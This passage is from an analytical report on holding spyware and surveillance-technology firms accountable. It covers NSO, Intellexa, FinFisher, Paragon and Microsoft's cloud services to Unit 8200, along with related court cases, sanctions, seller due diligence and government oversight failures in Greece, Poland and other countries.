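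In May 2025, a jury awarded WhatsApp $444,719 for its losses and $167,254,000 in punitive damages against NSO, about 376 times as much. Judge Hamilton capped the punitive damages at nine times the losses. That reduced them to $4,002,471, the figure reported in MLex's *US judge issues permanent injunction against NSO, cuts damages in spyware case* (2025), and brought the total to about $4.4 million. Saudi Arabia alone reportedly paid $55 million for Pegasus in 2017, so damages on this scale would not deter a company with a few such customers.

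The October 2025 injunction matters more because it forbids NSO from targeting WhatsApp or its users again. NSO had told the court that such an order could "force NSO Group out of business". CyberScoop's *Judge forbids NSO Group from targeting WhatsApp users* notes that the order does not cover Meta's other products or bind NSO's customers. John Scott-Railton of Citizen Lab still thought the order "seriously dims" the value of the spyware.

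NSO asked the court to pause the injunction during its appeal, arguing partly that the injunction would stop the US government from using NSO's products, CyberScoop reported. Hamilton refused, according to MLex's *NSO loses bid to stay US injunction* (2025). The appeal covers liability, the injunction and damages. Outside groups filed briefs in May 2026, including the Knight Institute, a free speech centre at Columbia, which summarises the case in *WhatsApp v. NSO Group* (2026).

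The case also produced information that no licensing office had published. Testimony showed that a Pegasus customer only had to enter a phone number and NSO's system did the rest, although NSO had long maintained that its customers operated Pegasus. NSO also admitted that it kept using a method that relied on WhatsApp until after May 2020, several months after WhatsApp sued.

Israel, NSO's home state, made disclosure harder. The Access Now brief cites Amnesty's account of how the Israeli government tried to suppress revelations in the case, and a report in *El País* that Israel had blocked a Spanish judge's investigation of Pegasus. Although a democracy's courts can compel evidence, another democracy may hold that evidence and refuse to release it.

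WhatsApp went back to court in June 2026. It said it had stopped new NSO-linked attempts to trick users into clicking malicious links, and asked Judge Hamilton to hold NSO in contempt. Citizen Lab's *WhatsApp Accuses NSO of Fresh Pegasus Targeting* (2026) quotes Scott-Railton as telling the *Financial Times* that NSO was treating US courts as "something to bypass".

On 16 October, Hamilton denied WhatsApp's request to hold NSO in contempt. Smalley (2026), in *Judge denies WhatsApp’s bid to hold spyware maker in contempt*, reports that WhatsApp relied on one security engineer, who had found 23 accounts resembling earlier NSO test accounts. WhatsApp would not reveal exactly how, because spyware companies could use the details to hide better. Hamilton concluded that WhatsApp had taken "a calculated risk" and had not supplied clear and convincing evidence.

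This doesn't establish that NSO obeyed the injunction, but it shows how hard such an order is to enforce when the plaintiff's best evidence is information it also relies on to protect its systems. Apple faced the same problem in 2024 and dropped its own suit against NSO to avoid exposing security information.

### Sanctions on Intellexa

The United States put four Intellexa companies on the Entity List in July 2023. In 2024 the Treasury sanctioned the group's founder Tal Dilian, six other people and several companies. These were the first US sanctions over the misuse of spyware, and they were much broader than the measures against NSO.

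Intellexa continued operating. Some of the servers that delivered Predator went offline in early 2024, but the security company Recorded Future found new ones within months. In December 2025 Google reported that Intellexa was still obtaining and using previously unknown software flaws. Amnesty described an attempted Predator attack on a human rights lawyer in Pakistan in the summer of 2025.

Sanctions may still have raised Intellexa's costs, cut its profits or frightened away some customers. But its companies were spread over several countries, and its customers were governments that could pay from outside the American banking system. A firm like this has less to lose from American penalties than Sandvine did.

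At the end of December 2025 the Treasury lifted its sanctions on three of the seven people: Sara Hamou, Andrea Gambazzi and Merom Harpaz (Bloomberg Government, *US Lifts Sanctions on Trio Accused of Work on ‘Predator’ Spyware*, 2025). According to *Trump administration removes three spyware-linked executives from sanctions list*, the Treasury said that they had petitioned for removal and shown that they were separating themselves from Intellexa. Dilian remained under sanctions.

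Sanctions are supposed to be lifted on people who leave a sanctioned business, since otherwise they would have no reason to leave. But the Treasury published no evidence that would let outsiders check whether the people it removed had separated from the business. Two months later a Greek court convicted Hamou and Dilian over the use of Predator in Greece, but the case concerned earlier conduct, so the convictions don't contradict the Treasury's explanation.

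### Prosecutions in Germany and France

FinFisher is the only company here that closed, and prosecutors in Germany, its home country, played the largest part in its closure. In 2019 four German organisations filed a criminal complaint over the company's FinSpy spyware, which had been found on a fake website aimed at Turkish opposition supporters. Police searched 15 premises in Germany and Romania in 2020. Prosecutors later moved to seize money in the company's accounts, and FinFisher filed for insolvency and shut down in 2022.

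In May 2023 Munich prosecutors charged four former managers with selling the surveillance software FinSpy to Turkey's intelligence service without an export licence, under a contract worth about €5 million. The prosecutors have to prove only that the sale needed a licence and that the managers knowingly went ahead without one, which is much easier than proving that Turkey used FinSpy for repression. Because the case depends on the licensing rules, the managers would have had a defence if a German official had approved the sale.

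The engineering firm Amesys sold Libya an internet surveillance system called Eagle in 2007. Two human rights organisations filed a complaint over the sale in 2011, after Muammar Gaddafi's government lost control of Tripoli. In 2021 French investigating judges charged Amesys's former head with complicity in torture. They also charged three managers of Nexa, which had taken over the surveillance business, over a later sale to Egypt. According to French press reports, an appeal court lifted the charges over Egypt in late 2022 and upheld those over Libya.

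To convict someone of complicity in torture, a court has to connect the sale of a surveillance system to what happened in a particular prison. Ten years passed between the first complaint and the first charges. The threat of prosecution evidently did little to restrain the business. The sale to Egypt took place around 2014, three years after the complaint about Libya, and Nexa later became a partner of Intellexa.

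### Cisco and the victims' route to court

Victims of repression abroad have lost one of their main ways to sue companies in the United States. In 2011 members of Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China, sued the American network company Cisco. They alleged that Cisco had developed technology for the Chinese authorities that helped police identify and catch them, and that the police then tortured them. No court tested those allegations at a trial, because the two sides were still arguing over whether American law allowed the suit.

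The plaintiffs mainly relied on the Alien Tort Statute of 1789, which lets federal courts hear foreigners' claims over violations of international law. The statute doesn't specify which claims people can bring. In 2004 the Supreme Court left judges limited room to recognise new ones. A district court dismissed the Cisco case in 2014, but an appeals court revived most of it in 2023 and accepted that a company could be liable for aiding and abetting.

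The Supreme Court reversed that decision on 23 June 2026. In *Cisco Systems, Inc. v. Doe* (2026), Justice Amy Coney Barrett wrote for six justices that courts may not create such claims. She argued that judges had only ever had narrow authority to do so, and that the power to create new claims belongs to Congress. She also argued that these suits risk harming foreign relations because they generally require an American court to examine what a foreign government did. The Court held that a 1991 law letting victims sue anyone who "subjects" a person to torture does not cover people who only assist the torturer, so the claim against two Cisco executives failed as well. In July, the Court issued the order sending the case back to the appeals court, *Cisco Systems, Inc., et al. v. Doe I, et al* (2026).

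The practical loss is greater than the number of judgments suggests. Few plaintiffs won a final judgment under the old statute, but many obtained large settlements, as the Court acknowledges in its opinion. Companies now have much less reason to settle. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Supreme Court All But Ends Corporate Liability for Aiding-and-Abetting Human Rights Abuses* tells companies that the ruling has "largely closed that door". A Council on Foreign Relations article objects that the ruling prevents federal courts from ever examining Cisco's role. Barrett answers that Congress can change the law, but Congress has been slow to regulate American sales to foreign police.

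The ruling does not affect claims under hacking laws. Bloomberg Law's *El Salvador-Based Reporters Revive Spying Suit Against NSO Group* (2025) reports that in July 2025 an appeals court revived a case that journalists based in El Salvador had brought against NSO over attacks on their phones. Hacking laws fit this kind of case because NSO's system broke into the phones. They would not help against a company that sells a database, camera network or AI model that a police force uses on information it already has.

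Across these cases, claims about a specific technical breach got further than claims about repression. WhatsApp won because NSO misused its servers, and FinFisher collapsed because German prosecutors pursued it over a missing licence. Cases that tried to hold a supplier responsible for torture have moved slowly in France and failed in the United States.

### Did the penalties shrink the market?

Penalties have closed or weakened individual companies, but there is little evidence that they shrank the market. Companies continue to change names and move between countries. The 2025 survey by Roberts and colleagues also found that companies still clustered in Israel, India and Italy in 2024 and that founders still started new firms.

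The survey counts companies, investors and people. It doesn't measure sales, prices or the number of phones hacked, so the market could have lost revenue while gaining participants. The market might also have grown faster without the penalties.

Money from the United States, the country imposing most of the penalties, has become more important. All 20 additional American investors in the survey entered the market in 2024. The Record's *US investors in spyware firms nearly tripled in 2024* gives totals of 31 investors for the United States, 26 for Israel and 12 for Italy. By those figures the American lead over Israel is small, although the survey's text says the United States had three times as many investors as the next-highest countries. The totals don't measure how much anyone invested.

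The private equity firm AE Industrial Partners, one of the new investors, put money into Paragon in late 2024. The Italian government used Paragon's spyware, Graphite, against human rights defenders. Americans could also invest in Candiru, even though it was on the Entity List, because the Treasury had not sanctioned it.

Roberts and colleagues think this investment undermines American policy, and want stronger disclosure rules for investors. An article in Lawfare argues instead that American money gives Washington a chance to control the industry. This argument has some merit, because American courts and regulators can reach an American owner more easily than a holding company in the British Virgin Islands. But that helps only if the government uses its power. American owners can also help a spyware company win American customers and political support; NSO's new owners, for example, appointed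 a friend of the president within weeks.

### Dependence and politics

On one view, penalties work when a company depends on the country that imposes them. Sandvine fits this view best. Intellexa also fits, because it was less dependent and changed less. NSO fits less well. It depended on the United States enough to lose much of its value and spend years seeking removal from the blacklist, but there is no good evidence that its customers stopped abusing Pegasus. A dependent company can respond by changing its conduct or by lobbying the government to lift the penalty, and lobbying may cost less than giving up repressive customers. *How Little We Know About Spyware Makers' Government Ties* (Panagiotopoulos, 2026) reports that Candiru, Paragon and Intellexa have also hired lobbyists, lawyers or consultants. The consultants' work has included attempts to reverse trade restrictions and visa bans.

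The other view is that penalties depend on who governs. The United States introduced most of the measures described here under Biden. Under Trump, it lifted some of the Intellexa sanctions, resumed the Paragon contract and, Law360 reported, asked the Supreme Court to rule for Cisco. The same pattern appears outside surveillance. *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) reports that a panel of government agencies had approved adding the Chinese AI company DeepSeek and more than 100 others to the Entity List, but the administration held back to avoid friction with Beijing.

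Party politics doesn't explain everything. Biden's administration removed Sandvine from the list, while Trump's kept NSO on it for at least its first 16 months, despite the lobbying. Trump's administration also continues to add companies when its own priorities are at stake, including seven in Southeast Asia in November 2026 over suspected diversion of AI chips to China, according to International Business Times' *US Blacklists Nvidia-Linked Firm Over China Chip Fears* (2026). WhatsApp's injunction outlasted the change of president because a judge controls it. These few cases most plausibly suggest that dependence determines how much a penalty can hurt, while the government in power decides whether to use it and what counts as reform.

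AI developers depend unusually heavily on American technology. An Entity List designation would hurt a foreign developer that needs American chips or rents American servers at least as much as it hurt Sandvine. In 2019 the United States also listed some users, including police bureaus in Xinjiang, along with Chinese AI companies such as SenseTime. But the list applies to foreign organisations, so if an American developer supplied a repressive user, the government could list the customer but not the developer. After the Cisco ruling, the victims would also have much less chance of suing the developer in an American court.

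## Sellers' checks on their customers

Blacklists and lawsuits usually come after the harm, but sellers deal with their customers from the start. Most large surveillance and cloud companies now promise some due diligence, which means checking a customer and its likely use of the product before and after the sale. NSO, Paragon and Microsoft had all made such promises before outsiders linked their products to spying on journalists, activists or civilians. In each case, outsiders did most of the investigating.

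### What a seller can see

Suppose a foreign police force wants to buy a surveillance product. The seller can screen the country and the agency, write limits into the contract, build limits into the product, audit its use and suspend a customer who breaks the rules. How much it can see depends largely on whose computers run the product:

| Step | Software at the customer's site | Service the seller hosts |
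|---|---|---|
| Screening | Public reports on the country and agency, and the buyer's own account of its plans | The same, plus sign-up and payment records |
| Contract terms | The seller learns of a breach if the customer or an outsider reports it | The seller can also compare the terms with account records |
| Technical limits | The seller sets them before delivery or in an update | The seller can change them at any time |
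| Audit | The customer must hand over its logs | The seller holds records of volumes and services used, and may be able to read the content |
| Suspension | The seller stops updates and support, but the installed copy may keep working | The seller closes the account, but the customer may already have copied its data |

Screening is the step where hosting helps least. Reports on a country's human rights record are easy to find, but they may reveal little about one police unit, and a reseller can hide the real buyer in either case. A host can also skip the check altogether, as Microsoft did when Landasoft signed up through a self-service portal. (Microsoft retired the portal in 2021.)

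Technical limits are more reliable than promises, but they are crude. A seller can cap how many phones a customer may hack at once or block numbers from certain countries, but both limits apply equally to journalists and drug traffickers whose numbers share a country code.

Commercial spyware falls between the two columns, because the customer keeps its own files but still needs the maker's updates and often the maker's servers. Suspending service therefore hurts a spyware customer more than it hurts the owner of a filtering device like Sandvine's.

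### The EU's screening guidance

The guidelines that the Council of the European Union approved in October 2024 describe how an exporter should screen a sale that the catch-all clause might cover. One example is the sale of a data-retention system, which stores intercepted communications so that police can search them later. SIPRI cites such systems as an example of a product missing from the EU's control list, although Germany and Spain control them nationally.

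A company elsewhere in the EU would first decide whether the system's main purpose was covert surveillance. It would then consider how a buyer could misuse the system, either on its own or as part of a larger one, and look for red flags such as reports of misuse of similar products. Next it would examine the buyer and any resellers, considering the buyer's end-use statement, human rights in the country and the risk of diversion. Finally, it would plan how to prevent harm, stop any activity that contributed to abuse and tell the licensing authority what it had found.

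The guidelines treat due diligence as a requirement but only encourage exporters to make these particular checks. This is because the 2021 regulation makes an exporter's duty to notify the authority depend on what its due diligence finds, but leaves it to guidelines to say how thorough that due diligence must be. The Commission issued the guidelines as a recommendation, which, as Hughes Hubbard's *EU Commission publishes new guidelines on scope of catch all controls* points out, does not legally bind exporters. A company that makes a cursory check and learns nothing has probably not broken a clear rule.

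Flexible guidance can suit a market where products change quickly, but exporters had asked for concrete examples and case studies, and the guidelines contain no case studies. SIPRI found that companies and governments had made little use of the catch-all clause by late 2024, probably in part because exporters did not know how to apply it. Human Rights Watch wants the EU to make thorough risk assessments compulsory and to require sellers of products already on the control list to report signs of possible misuse.

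Even if the checks were compulsory, their content would need to improve. For example, the red flag about buyers with ties to a repressive government applies to every police or intelligence agency in a repressive country, and the guidelines don't specify how many red flags should end a sale. The guidelines also tell the exporter to review the intended use "before and during any transaction", based on the buyer's written statements. They say much less about how to monitor a customer after delivery.

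### NSO's policy and its customers

NSO adopted a human rights policy in September 2019, seven months after the private equity firm Novalpina Capital bought into the company and promised to improve its record. Axios' *Controversial spyware firm claims new human rights safeguards* (2019) reports that the policy committed NSO to follow the International Bill of Human Rights, and the company said it had already ended three contracts over abuses. Amnesty International replied in *Israeli spyware firm NSO must match words with action* (2019) that the policy came too late for scores of activists governments had targeted with NSO's spyware.

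According to NSO Group's *NSO Transparency Report*, published in June 2021, the company evaluates prospective customers before signing a contract, trains its staff in human rights, investigates allegations of misuse and can end the contract if it confirms them. In a separate statement, NSO says customers must promise to use Pegasus only against crime and terrorism. They must also notify NSO immediately of any potential misuse, including their own, such as hacking a reporter's phone.

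NSO has said that it cannot see whom its customers target, but that customers must give it this information when it investigates them. An investigation therefore usually needs an allegation, and allegations tend to come from people who examine hacked phones. In January 2022, Citizen Lab and Access Now reported finding Pegasus on the phones of 35 journalists and civil society workers in El Salvador. The infections occurred between July 2020 and November 2021, while the policy was fully in force.

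One case shows what NSO could do after learning that a customer had misused Pegasus. In 2021 the High Court in London found that agents of Dubai's ruler had used the spyware against his former wife, Princess Haya, and her lawyers during a custody dispute. NSO had warned one of the lawyers in August 2020 through its adviser Cherie Blair, at about the time a Citizen Lab researcher independently traced the hacking. NSO later ended the customer's contract and blocked Pegasus from British numbers, which protected people in Britain but not Emirati dissidents with Emirati phones.

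By NSO's own account, enforcing the policy cost it money. The 2021 report put the revenue lost from disconnecting five customers since 2016 at more than $100 million, at a time when NSO had 60 customers in 40 countries. The company also said it had turned down about 15 percent of potential Pegasus sales in the year to April 2021 over human rights concerns. NSO Group's *Transparency and Responsibility Report 2023* (2023) reported six more suspended or terminated customers and a further $57 million in lost revenue. If these figures are right, the screening stopped some sales that critics never learned about.

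Nobody outside NSO can check them, because the reports don't name the customers. In a letter with other rights groups, Amnesty International (2021) argued that NSO could publish details of its vetting process, and asked whether an independent body with full access would carry out the audits NSO had promised. NSO has since disclosed less. *Critics pan spyware maker NSO's transparency claims* notes that the report NSO released in January 2026 omits how many customers it rejected, investigated, suspended or terminated. NSO was trying to enter the American market at the time, when evidence of enforcement should have been most useful to it.

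### Paragon in Italy

Paragon presented itself as a more careful competitor. It said it licensed its spyware, Graphite, only to certain democracies, chiefly the United States and its allies, and that its terms banned illicit targeting of journalists. Its screening thus relied on the same idea as the argument for democratic AI, that a customer's form of government predicts its conduct.

In January 2025 WhatsApp warned roughly 90 users that they had been targeted with the spyware Graphite. They included Francesco Cancellato, editor of the Italian news site Fanpage, and Luca Casarini and Beppe Caccia, who work for a group that rescues migrants at sea. *Spied on by governments with Israeli spyware* (Rijtano, 2026) reports that Italy's intelligence services had targeted Casarini, Caccia and another activist, David Yambio. Copasir, the Italian parliament's intelligence oversight committee, found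 that surveillance lawful. The activists dispute the reasons given for it.

Paragon and Italy disagree about how their contract ended. Within a week of WhatsApp's warning, the Guardian reported that Paragon had suspended Italy and then terminated the contract after concluding that Italy had broken its terms. The Italian government told parliament that the contract was still in force, then said that both sides had agreed to a suspension. In June 2025 Copasir also described the ending as mutual. Paragon responded in the Israeli newspaper Haaretz that it had offered the government and parliament a way to check whether anyone had used Graphite against Cancellato, and had ended the contracts because they declined. Italy's intelligence department answered that it had refused because such checks would be invasive and incompatible with national security.

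Both accounts imply that Paragon could not settle the question without Italy's help. According to Copasir's report, this is because each use of Graphite is logged on the customer's server, in a record that the customer cannot erase and Paragon cannot read. The committee examined the records and found no sign that the Italian services had targeted Cancellato. A few days later, Citizen Lab reported finding traces of Graphite on the iPhone of Ciro Pellegrino, a colleague of Cancellato, but did not identify the government responsible.

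By its own account, Paragon was willing to drop a Western European customer, which is more than Hacking Team is known to have done in its dealings with Ethiopia. But Paragon acted only after a messaging company discovered the targeting. It has not published what the Italian contracts were worth. It kept its American business, as US immigration authorities resumed their contract that August.

### Microsoft and Unit 8200

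Microsoft's case is closer to frontier AI, because its customer, Unit 8200, used general-purpose storage and AI services that Microsoft hosted. Unit 8200 is an Israeli military intelligence agency comparable to the US National Security Agency. Davies and Abraham (2025) reported in the Guardian article *A million calls an hour* that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, met the unit's commander in late 2021 and supported a plan to give the unit a separate area within Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform. The unit then built a system that stored recordings of millions of phone calls made each day by Palestinians in Gaza and the West Bank. Microsoft says that nobody told Nadella what kind of data the unit would store (The Decoder, *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones after investigation*).

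Microsoft had already reviewed its work for the Israeli military after earlier press reports. In May 2025, after interviewing dozens of employees and assessing documents, Microsoft (2025) announced that it had found no evidence that the defence ministry had broken its terms of service. The Guardian published its investigation on 6 August, and nine days later Microsoft hired the law firm Covington & Burling for a second review. On 25 September Microsoft's president, Brad Smith (2025), told employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the company had cut off some of the ministry's cloud storage and AI services.

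The second review covered Microsoft's business records, including financial statements, internal documents, emails and messages. The investigators did not open anything the ministry had stored, because Microsoft promises customers that it will not access their content in this kind of inquiry. They also could not see the government cloud that other companies supplied, or Microsoft software running on the ministry's own servers.

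Even so, the business records contained evidence that the ministry used storage in the Netherlands and AI services, which supported parts of the Guardian's report. According to leaked documents, the Israeli military had 11,500 terabytes of data on Azure in the Netherlands. A host that sees an intelligence agency storing that much has reason to ask what the data is, though volume alone doesn't prove surveillance, since video archives and backups also take up space.

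Microsoft's privacy promise cannot fully explain why the first review missed this. *Risky Business*, a briefing for shareholders, notes that the Guardian relied partly on Microsoft's internal documents and that some engineers reportedly knew the unit was storing raw intelligence. At least some of the evidence was therefore inside the company during the first review. The reviewers may not have looked in the right place, or staff may have felt unable to tell them. Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, issued in June 2026, gives some support to the second possibility, since one of its five planned improvements is to re-examine how Microsoft manages employees' security clearances in certain countries.

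The cut-off came seven weeks after the Guardian's article, by which time the recordings had probably gone. Unit 8200 appears to have moved them out of the Netherlands within days of publication, according to Davies and Abraham (2025), in *Microsoft blocks Israel’s use of its technology in mass surveillance of Palestinians*. Microsoft's summary mentions press reports that the ministry planned to transfer the data to a competing cloud. Microsoft's decision to withdraw tools the unit had been using may have disrupted its work, but it gave no evident protection to the people whose calls the unit had recorded.

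Journalists triggered the decision, with help from sources inside Microsoft and Israeli intelligence. Smith thanked the Guardian for information that Microsoft "could not access in light of our customer privacy commitments". Employees had also protested for months, and Windows Central's *Microsoft moves to block Israeli military from using some Azure cloud* reports that the company fired five of them in connection with the protests. Microsoft has since opened an anonymous channel for staff to report concerns about how customers use its technology.

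Microsoft has not disclosed how much revenue it gave up, and it kept the ministry as a customer for other services. The exposure seems to have hurt Microsoft more than the lost revenue. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties filed a data protection complaint, and a shareholder proposal for a report on Microsoft's human rights checks failed with 26 percent of the vote. In May 2026 the head of Microsoft's Israeli business left amid the controversy. EFF, an American digital rights group, welcomed the departure as a sign of accountability but criticised Microsoft for not publishing its full findings or specifying which services it had suspended.

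### May a seller watch police operations?

Surveillance companies have a serious argument against closer monitoring of their customers. A police force usually has a legal duty to keep its targets secret. If employees of a foreign company could see who the targets were, they might warn a suspect or pass the names to their own government. Italy, as a customer, made a similar argument when it refused Paragon's checks. Smith's argument was about privacy. Microsoft also stores files for newspapers, lawyers and political parties, and a company that reads one customer's content to look for abuse could read theirs.

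This is a good reason not to let a seller browse live investigations, but much useful monitoring can be done without names. A seller can count targets, block country codes and notice when a small agency suddenly uses ten times its usual storage. Companies have also had more information than they admitted, as FinFisher's logs from Bahrain and the testimony about Pegasus in the WhatsApp case showed.

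The shareholder briefing calls Microsoft's deference to its privacy commitments "a choice that limits its own ability" to assess abuses. This is fair, because Microsoft wrote the commitments. It could offer intelligence agencies a different contract that lets an independent auditor with a security clearance inspect how they use its services after a credible allegation, without changing its promise to other customers. Some agencies would refuse and go to a competitor, as Unit 8200 reportedly planned to do anyway.

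Italy had a version of this arrangement, since Copasir could read logs that Paragon could not. It worked imperfectly and depended on a parliament with the power to demand the records. Many of NSO's customers have had no such body overseeing them. Where no such body exists, a seller that cannot lawfully read the logs has nobody to read them on its behalf, and its only reliable check is to refuse the sale.

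## When democratic governments are the users

Copasir, an Italian parliamentary committee, could inspect the logs of Paragon's spyware because Italian law gives it authority over the intelligence services. Most democracies divide oversight of surveillance among several bodies. A judge or prosecutor approves surveillance in advance, the legislature writes the rules and can question officials, a data protection authority inspects records, and courts hear complaints afterwards. Journalists can't demand records, but in Europe's spyware cases they and outside researchers found most of the evidence that started official investigations.

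All these bodies depend on information from the agency they supervise. An agency can ask a judge for approval without describing the tool it will use, or classify the records a court needs. A government with a parliamentary majority can also vote down an inquiry into itself.

### Predator in Greece

In 2019 the new Greek prime minister, Kyriakos Mitsotakis, put the National Intelligence Service (EYP) under his own office. EYP needed a prosecutor's order to wiretap someone, but prosecutors could issue one on national security grounds without explaining why that person was a threat. ADAE, the independent authority that protects private communications, counted 15,475 national security orders in 2021, or about 42 a day, so prosecutors can't have examined many of them closely.

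EYP began wiretapping Thanasis Koukakis, a financial journalist, in June 2020. That August he asked ADAE whether anyone was monitoring him, and the wiretap ended the same day. Before ADAE replied, parliament changed the law so that the authority could no longer tell people about wiretaps justified by national security. ADAE told Koukakis only that it had found nothing unlawful.

Someone then infected his phone with Predator, Intellexa's spyware, and Citizen Lab found the infection in March 2022. According to Amnesty International's *Greece* (2026), Nikos Androulakis, leader of the opposition party PASOK, discovered four months later that Predator had targeted his phone too.

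The government admitted that EYP had wiretapped Androulakis but said the wiretap was legal. It has always denied buying or using Predator, which nobody in Greece, including the state, could legally use at the time. The head of EYP, Panagiotis Kontoleon, and the prime minister's nephew and chief aide, Grigoris Dimitriadis, lost their posts in August 2022. Voters re-elected the governing party, New Democracy, in June 2023.

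The European Parliament (2026) notes that in many cases EYP, Greece's intelligence service, was wiretapping the same people who were targeted with Predator spyware. This suggests that one organisation directed both kinds of surveillance. A foreign intelligence service might also have targeted Greek ministers and party leaders, but it would have had less reason to target a journalist who investigated Greek banks.

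In July 2024 a Supreme Court prosecutor cleared EYP and political officials of wrongdoing. The only people tried were four private individuals, who were charged with misdemeanours. On 26 February 2026 an Athens judge convicted all four: Intellexa's founder Tal Dilian, his business partner Sara Hamou, the former Intellexa shareholder Felix Bitzios, and Giannis Lavranos, whose company allegedly procured Predator. The Greek newspaper To Vima reported that the prosecution began with 116 alleged targets. The judge excluded 20 instances that involved only test messages, made other corrections, and counted 87 victims.

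Each defendant received a sentence of 126 years and eight months. Human Rights Watch (2026) explains that Greek law caps the total at eight years because the offences were misdemeanours. The judge suspended the sentences pending an appeal, which a three-judge court is due to hear on 11 December 2026.

No intelligence officer or politician has stood trial. The judge found that the four defendants had acted together with third parties, and sent the trial record to prosecutors so they could investigate others and consider espionage charges. On 27 April the Supreme Court prosecutor, Konstantinos Tzavellas, declined to reopen the case because he considered the new evidence insufficient. When a parliamentary committee asked him to explain, he replied by letter that prosecutors do not answer to parliament for judicial decisions.

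Tzavellas's successor, Evangelos Bakelas, has also refused. In August he rejected a request from Antonis Samaras, a former prime minister (Δούνης, *Άρείος Πάγος*, 2026). In November he shelved a complaint from a serving EYP employee. According to Newpost's *Υποκλοπές* (2026), Bakelas reasoned that espionage requires a state secret, that earlier investigators had found none and that the complaint contained nothing new. This may be sound Greek law, but victims have little chance when the state holds the files and they must supply new evidence before prosecutors will look for any.

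Parliament has done no better. Its rules let 120 of the 300 members force an inquiry over the majority's objection. *Parliament rejects surveillance probe* (Millet News, 2026) reports that in May 2026 New Democracy's Makis Voridis argued that an inquiry into EYP concerned national defence or foreign policy and therefore needed 151 votes. PASOK's proposal failed, with 155 members voting against it. The Press Project reported that Voridis also opposed calling Dilian and Dimitriadis before a parliamentary committee, arguing that neither held public office and that nobody had proved Dilian worked with EYP. The second argument is circular, because the opposition wanted to ask Dilian whether he had worked with EYP.

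There is some evidence to question Dilian about. The opposition party Syriza says he has referred to dozens of emails with state employees, mainly at EYP, about the operation of Predator. In July the victims' lawyer said Dilian had told an Israeli court that he sold the spyware to Greek state bodies, according to the Turkish news agency Anadolu Ajansı (2026). Both accounts come from the government's opponents, and Dilian, who has been convicted, has an obvious reason to blame the state.

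The people involved can still sue in Greek civil courts. Eight victims have sued Intellexa and people linked to it for €1 million each, according to The Straits Times' *Greek wiretapping victims sue spyware firm Intellexa for damages* (2026). Dimitriadis has sued members of the press, but in July judges rejected his second suit against a journalist who covered the affair. In *Court rejects former prime ministerial aide's second SLAPP against Predatorgate journalist*, Simits (2026) describes the suit as meant to silence reporting. Koukakis has taken Greece to the European Court of Human Rights, arguing that it never conducted an independent and effective investigation, according to Dnews' *Greek Predator Spyware Case Moves to European Human-Rights Court* (2026).

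### Pegasus in Poland, Hungary and Spain

Poland is the best European example of what a change of government can reveal. In 2019, while Krzysztof Brejza was running the main opposition's election campaign, the Central Anti-Corruption Bureau hacked his phone with NSO's Pegasus spyware. Brejza told Rijtano that the operation copied 85,000 messages from a ten-year period, and that national television broadcast doctored versions to discredit him. The governing party, Law and Justice, won that election but lost power in 2023.

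The next justice minister, Adam Bodnar, gave parliament figures that no Polish victim could have obtained before. State agencies had used Pegasus against 578 people:

| Year | People targeted |
|---|---|
| 2017 | 6 |
| 2018 | 100 |
| 2019 | 140 |
| 2020 | 161 |
| 2021 | 162 |
| 2022 | 9 |

Polish agencies almost stopped using Pegasus in 2022, while Law and Justice still governed. An international group of news organisations had exposed Pegasus in July 2021, and Israel then shortened the list of countries its firms could sell cyber tools to. NSO, the Israeli supplier, reportedly ended Poland's licence around then. NSO and Israel therefore seem to have restrained the Polish agencies more than Polish institutions did.

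Polish courts had approved surveillance in many of these cases, but judges said that the applications did not mention Pegasus. Without that information, a judge might think she is approving a wiretap when she is letting investigators copy ten years of messages. Prosecutors now accuse the former justice minister, Zbigniew Ziobro, of misusing a fund for crime victims, including to buy Pegasus. He denies wrongdoing, and Hungary granted him asylum in January 2026. Rijtano reports that criminal investigations of the surveillance itself are moving slowly.

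In Hungary, under Viktor Orbán's government, the justice minister rather than a judge approved surveillance for national security. The European Court of Human Rights had ruled in 2016 that this system lacked adequate safeguards. After journalists found Pegasus on the phones of Hungarian reporters, the data protection authority investigated and said in 2022 that it had found nothing illegal. It classified much of the evidence until 2050, so the people targeted cannot check its conclusion.

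In 2022 Citizen Lab identified at least 65 Catalan politicians, activists and others as targets of commercial spyware. Spain's intelligence chief told a closed parliamentary committee that a Supreme Court judge had authorised surveillance of 18 of them, and the government dismissed the chief a few days later. Some of the 18 were separatist leaders whose movement had organised an illegal referendum, so the government had a better security argument than Poland had against Brejza. It has not accounted for the other cases, and secrecy still keeps victims from learning who spied on them and why.

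In June 2023 the European Parliament adopted recommendations from a committee that had spent over a year investigating these affairs. According to Rijtano, they asked states to notify people they had monitored and to let independent bodies see the data needed to investigate abuse. They also asked the European Commission to propose legislation, a fund for victims' legal costs and an independent laboratory to examine phones. By November 2026 the recommendations had not been implemented. Saskia Bricmont, a Green member of the committee, told Rijtano that "nothing has been done" by the Commission or the member states. Sophie in 't Veld, who wrote the committee's report, thinks governments learned that abuse has no consequences, and cites the later cases in Italy.

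Separately, the EU's Media Freedom Act has since August 2025 required states to get approval from a court or another independent body before putting spyware on a journalist's device, and has limited such use to serious crimes. It would not have helped Brejza, who is a politician. Governments also maintain that the EU treaties make national security their own responsibility, and they cited national security as the reason for most of the secrecy described here.

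### What American agencies can buy

In the United States, the police usually need a judge's warrant to search someone's phone. But many phone apps send location data to companies that sell it, and government agencies can buy it without a warrant. In a 2022 report, advisers to the US director of national intelligence observed that no American government could ever have ordered its citizens to carry tracking devices at all times. They warned that the location data being sold could reveal where people worship or which protests they attend.

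The government's legal argument starts with two Supreme Court decisions from the 1970s, which held that people lose constitutional protection for records they voluntarily give to a bank or telephone company. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the court made an exception, requiring a warrant before police could compel a phone company to hand over a week or more of a customer's location history. In 2021 the Defense Intelligence Agency told Congress that it didn't read *Carpenter* as applying to data it bought. The argument is that buying data doesn't compel anyone to hand it over, and that it would be odd to forbid only the government from buying data that an advertiser or a hedge fund can buy.

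Critics reply that *Carpenter* depended on how much a location history reveals about a person's life, which is the same whether or not the government paid for it. They add that the government, unlike an advertiser, can arrest people. Agencies have also broken their own rules. In 2023 the inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security found that three of its agencies had used commercial location data without the required privacy reviews, and that one official had used it to track colleagues.

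The Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act would require agencies to get a court order before buying data that they would need an order to demand. The House of Representatives passed it in April 2024 by 219 votes to 199, but the Senate never voted on it. Another bill, the Government Surveillance Reform Act, would combine that rule with a warrant requirement for searches of foreign intelligence data.

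### Immigration enforcement

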